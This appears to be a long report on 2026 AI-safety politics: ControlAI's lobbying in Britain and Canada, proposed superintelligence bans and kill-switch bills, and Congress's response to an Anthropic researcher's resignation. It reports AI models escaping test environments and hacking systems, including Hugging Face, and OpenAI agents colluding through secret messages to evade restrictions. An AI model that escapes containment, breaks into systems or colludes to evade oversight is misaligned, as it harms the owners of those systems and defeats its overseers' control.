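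Later that month another peer quoted the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, on AI systems that might evade human control. The transcript, also on Westminster Brief, includes a warning from the government's AI Security Institute about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Not everyone agreed that the matter was urgent. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Ranger said that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and that Britain was already in a global battle for AI business. He asked what the government had done for small British AI companies.

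In March Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment. The Commons had not considered it by early May, and the bill was still not law at the end of November.

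Sobel went further on September 8 and introduced a bill written by ControlAI, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain and to monitor and restrict work that could lead to it. People who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

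The bill defines superintelligence as systems that could seriously damage national security because they can disable, displace or get round the authorities. This definition avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence, but it would be hard to show that a system met it before the system had done any of those things. In practice, much would depend on the rules about earlier stages of development.

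Sobel presented the bill to the Commons mainly as a matter of security and sovereignty. He compared superintelligence to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", echoing the slogan of the campaign to leave the EU. Like the eleventh-century comparison, the rogue-power comparison assumes that superintelligence would be hostile, but it gives legislators a familiar reason to object to something in their own country.

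Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of at least four parties. They also asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Fewer lawmakers signed the letter than the 93 Westminster members who had backed the statement by May, as might be expected when the request is for a ban.

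The government said the bill was not the right approach. Its second reading, the first full debate, was set for November 13. A backbencher's bill very rarely becomes law without government support.

### Canada

ControlAI's work in Canada depends largely on one adviser, Samuel Buteau, who previously worked on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators there in just over nine months, including 34 whom Buteau briefed in February 2026.

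Canada requires lobbyists to register many of their contacts with legislators, so ControlAI's figures can be checked against an outside source. The tracking site Lobbied lists 114 communications by Buteau in the year to July 2026, some with two or three people at once. That is roughly consistent with ControlAI's figures.

ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* goes further than the British one by calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit developing superintelligence. The AI Governance Tracker lists 16 parliamentary signatories: three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, one independent, seven senators, and Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. Two of the Liberals, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former cabinet ministers.

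The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, so the campaign can claim about 35 supporters if Champoux's signature counts for the whole party, or 16 if it doesn't. Those totals are a little under a third and about one in eight of the lawmakers briefed. A party's endorsement may be worth more than a collection of individual ones if the party votes together, but it is weak evidence of how many of its MPs found the argument convincing.

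On December 1, 2025, AI researcher Connor Leahy and ControlAI co-founder Gabriel Alfour appeared before a Canadian House of Commons committee. Leahy asked MPs to prevent the development of superintelligence on Canadian soil and to seek an agreement that would also restrict AI systems' ability to improve themselves. In April 2026 Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, testified before a Canadian Senate committee alongside a law professor who argued that Canada needed to update its laws to deal with AI.

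In March 2026, the month before that Senate hearing, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), said the group's work had led to a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Buteau's meetings may well have helped, since MPs are more likely to call witnesses on a subject they have heard of. But other members of Parliament had their own reasons to study AI. On June 16, the Commons industry committee finished a broader inquiry that covered uses of AI in Canadian industry, defence and public trust. Giuliani, writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, said the committee expected to report in the autumn.

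The Canadian government has become more willing to discuss the danger but has not endorsed a ban. In September, after a researcher quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the government was following the matter closely and that there were solutions (CP24, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). Two weeks later, Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI at the United Nations (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). On November 10, Solomon said he was concerned about the most advanced systems, but that the government's first priority was the safety of Canadians and their children, privacy and data (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, 2026).

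### How much did the briefings change?

ControlAI's counts are probably about right, because the names are public, the debates are in the official record, and the Canadian register broadly matches the group's numbers. Its account of why this happened is harder to check, because no outsider sat in on the meetings or tested what legislators understood before or after them.

The lawmakers who gave up 45 minutes to hear about the dangers of AI were also probably more open to the argument than those who deleted the email, so a conversion rate of nearly one in two can't predict how the rest of Parliament would respond. García Martínez knows that parliamentarians are too polite to call a briefing a waste of time, and so looks at whether they sign, make introductions or offer to host events. Those actions are better evidence than compliments, but they still come only from people who agreed to meet.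 A campaign could learn more by inviting a random half of the legislators on its list first, then comparing what the two halves said in Parliament over the next few months.

Other things were also pushing legislators the same way. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images, and parliamentarians demanded a law on AI in response. Their letter, in TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2026), is about harm that had already happened and did not depend on superintelligence. García Martínez also credits deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked a different campaign group, PauseAI, according to Westminster Brief, and was worried about data centres' electricity use as well as loss of control.

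Then, in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped its test environment. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called it "an early warning shot" and asked for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency. Such an incident might have produced a bill even without the briefings, but the briefings probably affected which bill it was, because ControlAI already had a draft and an MP willing to introduce it.

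The British government's position has moved a long way since September, but not to the one the campaign wanted. In early October it was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself in ways that people might not be able to control. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement:

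- people can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, as the September letter had asked, and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He did not propose to ban superintelligence.

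Other events seem to have influenced Burnham more directly than the campaign did. Two days earlier he had questioned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about their companies' research. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, describes a letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute, which said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was no reliable evidence that today's safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. A cyberattack on the department that pays benefits, apparently carried out with AI tools, had also just shown how vulnerable the government was. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by early 2026, but under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. The campaign may have made it easier for Burnham to voice his concerns publicly, since more than a hundred politicians from several parties had already put their names to similar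 ones.

Voting is also much riskier for a legislator than signing a statement. British party managers tell MPs how to vote on most important bills, and MPs who disobey can lose their chance of promotion or even their place in the party. If the Commons ever votes on Sobel's shutdown amendment and the government opposes it, Labour MPs who support the statement will have to choose between the statement and their party.

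## Warnings from AI company staff and the US Congress in 2026

ControlAI's advisers persuade British legislators one meeting at a time. In Washington, over three days in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress began talking about human extinction after a researcher who had just left Anthropic posted a warning on X. Congress was already familiar with the idea, and the two bills that members mentioned most prominently predated the post.

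### Congress before September

On April 16, 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account published by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a wide range of worries. One member asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about fake pornography. A third feared that an AI with moral scruples might stop American forces from firing. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but wanted the government to seriously fund safety research.

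Campaigners had worked for years to get that question asked. One early group, the Center for AI Policy, lobbied Congress for strong safety laws until its money ran low, and its director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to close within 30 days. ControlAI says it has given more than 100 briefings in Congress since mid-2025 and helped constituents send over 195,000 messages. Its briefing count includes both members and their staff, so it is unclear how many legislators heard the argument in person. Three days before the roundtable, PauseAI US brought close to 100 people to a rally at the Capitol, and citizens from 18 states met their representatives, as felixdesimone describes in *A future worth fighting for*. Other campaigners sponsored social media posts and ran an eight-week fellowship for online creators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and one of them appeared in a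 viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders.

AI companies and their investors had far more money. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to a political network that wants a single federal law to override state rules on AI, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Congress also has a poor record on technology, and Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) pointed out in April that lawmakers had repeatedly got stuck on privacy and social media.

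During the summer, AI companies reported incidents that made the risk of losing control of AI no longer hypothetical, and that anyone could understand without an analogy. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and broken into real computer systems. OpenAI's model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Meta also reported an incident. A September statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to evade the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. One message read, "We should obey collective." Sanders's office presumably chose the most alarming messages,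 and an agent can produce such a sentence without having anything like loyalty.

Sam Altman was in closed meetings at the Capitol and the White House within days of the Hugging Face attack, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call (2026) reported that a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

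*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter of the bill who had also spoken at the April roundtable: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." This comparison lets someone who wants faster AI development support a safety rule. It works for systems that malfunction the way cars do, but the argument about extinction concerns systems that might plan around a kill switch, and a car doesn't plan around its brakes. A kill switch would be most useful for the kind of AI that escaped in July and least reliable for a superintelligence. Connor Leahy of ControlAI backed the bill but said that more work was needed on extinction.

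Sanders went further in August, when he asked the companies to pause, citing the escapes and researchers' use of AI to create new viruses, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). On September 3, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a forthcoming bill to ban superintelligence. Casar complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The same day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams noted that the act would produce only voluntary guidelines for using AI agents.

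### A resignation and its echoes

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, on September 8. He had spent three years training AI models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people "building AI" sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. He said that executives and senior researchers toned this down in the press but expressed fear in private. He accused the two companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

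Several people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (making AI systems' aims match what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

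These statements are strong evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe, but weaker evidence of what everyone "building AI" believes, since many researchers elsewhere put the risk near zero. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while Coxon's deadline was about four years away. NDTV reported that Hubinger also said the risk from present models is low and the worry is about superintelligence.

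The next day, Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. The article calls him a whistleblower, but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His warning was a forecast and a report of his colleagues' opinions, and he revealed no misconduct that a committee could investigate.

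### What politicians said

By September 11, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee that oversees the government's AI safety researchers, called the risk "scary as hell". Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the kill-switch bill, was calmer, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

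Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four more working days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Several Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they won a majority. Greg Landsman of Ohio called regulating AI "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt, because even the industry wanted rules. His view was optimistic, since the people asking for rules disagreed about what those rules should be.

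The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. Campaigners who advise saying plainly that AI could kill everyone should take this seriously, though it is one person's reaction. The lawmaker did not believe the extinction prediction but still wanted Congress to understand AI better, and supported a special committee on it, partly so that their own staff would not have to learn the subject.

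President Trump said on September 10 that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). The heads of several companies building AI were more worried about the technology than he was. On September 22, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would rename AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and described its development as a race, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

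Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, rarely agree, but on September 15 both spoke at a conference in Washington organised by the Future of Life Institute. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that both attacked the power of technology companies. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. This disagreement would make it difficult to turn their alliance into a law.

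### Why this warning travelled

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within a day or so. X counts repeat views, so 100 million views means fewer than 100 million people. Jan Leike's post complaining about OpenAI's attitude to safety when he left in May 2024 had 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post warning that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, makes this comparison and notes that more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023.

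Coxon's authority as an insider can't be the main reason his post spread. An insider's warning has more authority than a campaigner's, but Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, were also insiders and were far better known. The money Coxon gave up can't explain the post's initial spread either, because it already had more than 115 million views when he told Axios about his equity on September 9. His sacrifice mattered more afterwards, as an answer to people who said he was trying to make Anthropic look powerful.

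Few of the older resignations drew immediate public agreement from people still inside the company. A reader who doubted Coxon could see his former colleagues confirm his central claim within hours, at some risk to their careers. Such agreement could also reduce the embarrassment that may keep worried people quiet, though nobody has tested whether it did.

The wording probably helped too. Coxon said who was worried, what they feared and by when, without analogies to aliens, chess programs or medieval armies. Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a complaint about management, and Sharma's "peril" was vague. Coxon made a claim about other people's beliefs, which a reader can accept without following the steps from training an AI to losing control of it. This makes the inferential distance very short, but the reader doesn't learn why AI would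 be dangerous. Plain wording had also failed before, when people in the White House press room laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction in March 2023.

The biggest change between 2023 and 2026 was that AI systems had broken out of containment. None had done so when the press room laughed, four months after ChatGPT's release, but three companies had admitted to such incidents weeks before Coxon wrote. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 found catastrophe more believable after hearing about the Hugging Face attack, and lawmakers seem to have reacted in the same way. The incidents make it more plausible that people could lose control of an AI system, but they are much weaker evidence of extinction risk, because the agents stole access to computers and nobody died.

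Many Americans were already angry with the industry. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, as attention to Sharma's warning was fading. By September, 64% of people told Reuters/Ipsos that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data centres. Voters who dislike a company for raising their electricity bills may be quicker to believe it is also endangering everyone.

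Campaigners' contacts may help explain why Congress responded so quickly to the post, though they can't explain why so many people viewed it. Lieu had a bill ready and Sanders had announced one. Without those bills, Congress might have issued only a few statements of concern, the usual response to a viral post.

Luck could explain much of the rest of the post's reach. Lichtenberg describes an *availability cascade*, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and it can start by accident, depending on who shares a post in its first hour, for example. The post's reach therefore isn't evidence either way about whether Coxon was right. Because the agreement from insiders, the incidents and the anger about data centres all came at the same time,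 this one case can't show which of them were necessary for the post to spread.

### The case against the alarm

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that sceptics see talk of human extinction as advertising, a way to make a product seem all-powerful. Coxon denied this. He had given up his Anthropic shares, and it is hard to see how he would profit from the company's success. Hype about AI in general could raise the value of his OpenAI shares, but someone with that aim would hardly accuse OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives or suggest, as he did, that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

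Other critics suspected that the companies wanted rules that favoured them. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) quotes Cruz as saying that much of the talk looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect them from competitors. He had called the risk scary less than two weeks earlier, but the two views are compatible, since a company can exploit a real danger. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said companies used to ask him for regulation when he was governor, and that they meant "I don't want any competition." He also raised the moral objection that people with families shouldn't build something that will kill them.

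The suspicion of self-interest is better supported for the companies than for Coxon. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that on September 9 OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging them to pass "foundational" safety laws, and published a strategy that included industry-led standards. Dario Amodei then proposed allowing the biggest companies to coordinate a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, feared that this would create a cartel. They also suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending money very fast, might want to slow down for financial reasons. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's stock market listing "given everything happening with safety" could be read as a costly act of caution or as a sign that the company's finances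 were not ready for inspection.

Asking whom a proposed rule would hurt is a better test than guessing at motives. Licences can favour established companies, but the kill-switch bill applies only to the largest developers, so it would be poorly suited to shutting out startups. The bill to ban superintelligence would stop the leading companies from building what they most want to build.

Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back several groups that warn about AI. This matters because readers may think such groups are disinterested. But a funder who believes AI is dangerous is likely to give money to people who say so, and some of the loudest campaigners are critics of Anthropic.

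Scott's objection about families is harder to answer. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from current staff more shocking than the resignation. If Hubinger is right about the 10%, staying at the company needs a very good justification. The usual justification is that someone less careful would build the technology anyway. This may be sincere, and even correct, but every company in a race can say it. Coxon at least did what Scott said a person with his beliefs should do.

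Wimbish and Dayen also asked why Congress should panic when "you could just use existing laws", the same answer Michael Lind gave from the right. According to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. Lieu called this awkward and saw it as a reason to create a proper shutdown power. It also shows that officials can adapt existing laws when they want to.

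The main federal hacking law covers people who intentionally break into a computer, but when an AI agent breaks into one during a test, prosecutors might find that nobody intended it. A victim such as Hugging Face could still sue for negligence. But prosecution and lawsuits under existing law both come after the harm, which is also the weakness in Lind's argument. Journalists found the warnings frustrating for a different reason. One Fortune (2026) reporter wrote that posts like Coxon's left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

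### What reached Congress as a bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. A person who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and a company could face what Sanders's office called the "corporate death penalty". Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in statements to Cappelletti (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). One of them, Swante Scholz, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

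The bill's main definition of superintelligence is a problem because it sets a much lower bar than usual. The word usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans, but the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, according to the official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions.

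Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a fair reading, since Sanders argued for the bill by pointing out that existing systems had escaped control. A supporter might answer that dangerous traits should be illegal whenever they appear, and that the new department could supervise their removal. But then the bill would strictly regulate today's AI as well as ban a future one, and Congress should debate it as both. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had supported the kill switch, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach".

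Sanders compared the agreement he wanted with China to the arms treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and said AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Coxon had used no comparisons, but lawmakers needed them again once they had to argue for a particular remedy.

A more cautious bill had once seemed to have a better chance of passing. On September 10, people close to the talks said that Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were working on a safety bill, largely because of Coxon's resignation. If so, this is the clearest case of the warning influencing legislation. The senators hoped to introduce the bill within a week, but Politico reported an impasse the next day. The bill was still a draft on November 18, when *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) listed the federal proposals.

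| Proposal | When it appeared | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | Not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (voluntary guidelines) | Introduced September 3 | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced September 3, unveiled September 23 | Not law |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's safety bill | Talks reported September 10 | A draft at last report |
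| House select committee on AI | Proposed before and after Coxon's post | Under discussion for the next Congress |

House Democrats wanted the select committee to have the power to demand documents and testimony. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader, was reportedly open to the idea, but members of existing committees worried about losing influence. Meanwhile, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, and Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators with Hinton and Max Tegmark.

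California came closest to making new law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent safety assessments and AI auditors, and on September 18 ordered officials to speed up work on independent oversight. The legislature passed both bills before it could have known about Coxon, and neither requires a kill switch.

### After the election

By late October the company heads had lost some of the goodwill their warnings had earned. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with them and that they were becoming a serious political liability. Voters seemed more receptive than officials. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million on the elections, while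 the industry's side spent $27.9 million. However, the exit poll combined AI and data centres, so it can't show how many people were voting about extinction and how many about electricity bills. Ethanelasky still described the federal safety bills as low-salience and thought this left room to influence their wording.

Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out a more detailed plan. It called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the rules it wants from the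 government meant to control it. That charge is weak against the waiting period, which would slow Anthropic itself. It is more plausible for the rest of the plan, because a company that already has evaluators in its offices could easily comply.

The president's position on China had shifted slightly. After Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Nothing the two governments have announced limits what American companies may build.

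Casar had meanwhile begun promoting a narrower ban than the original. In November he said that prohibiting AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again asked for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, Newsweek reported. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.
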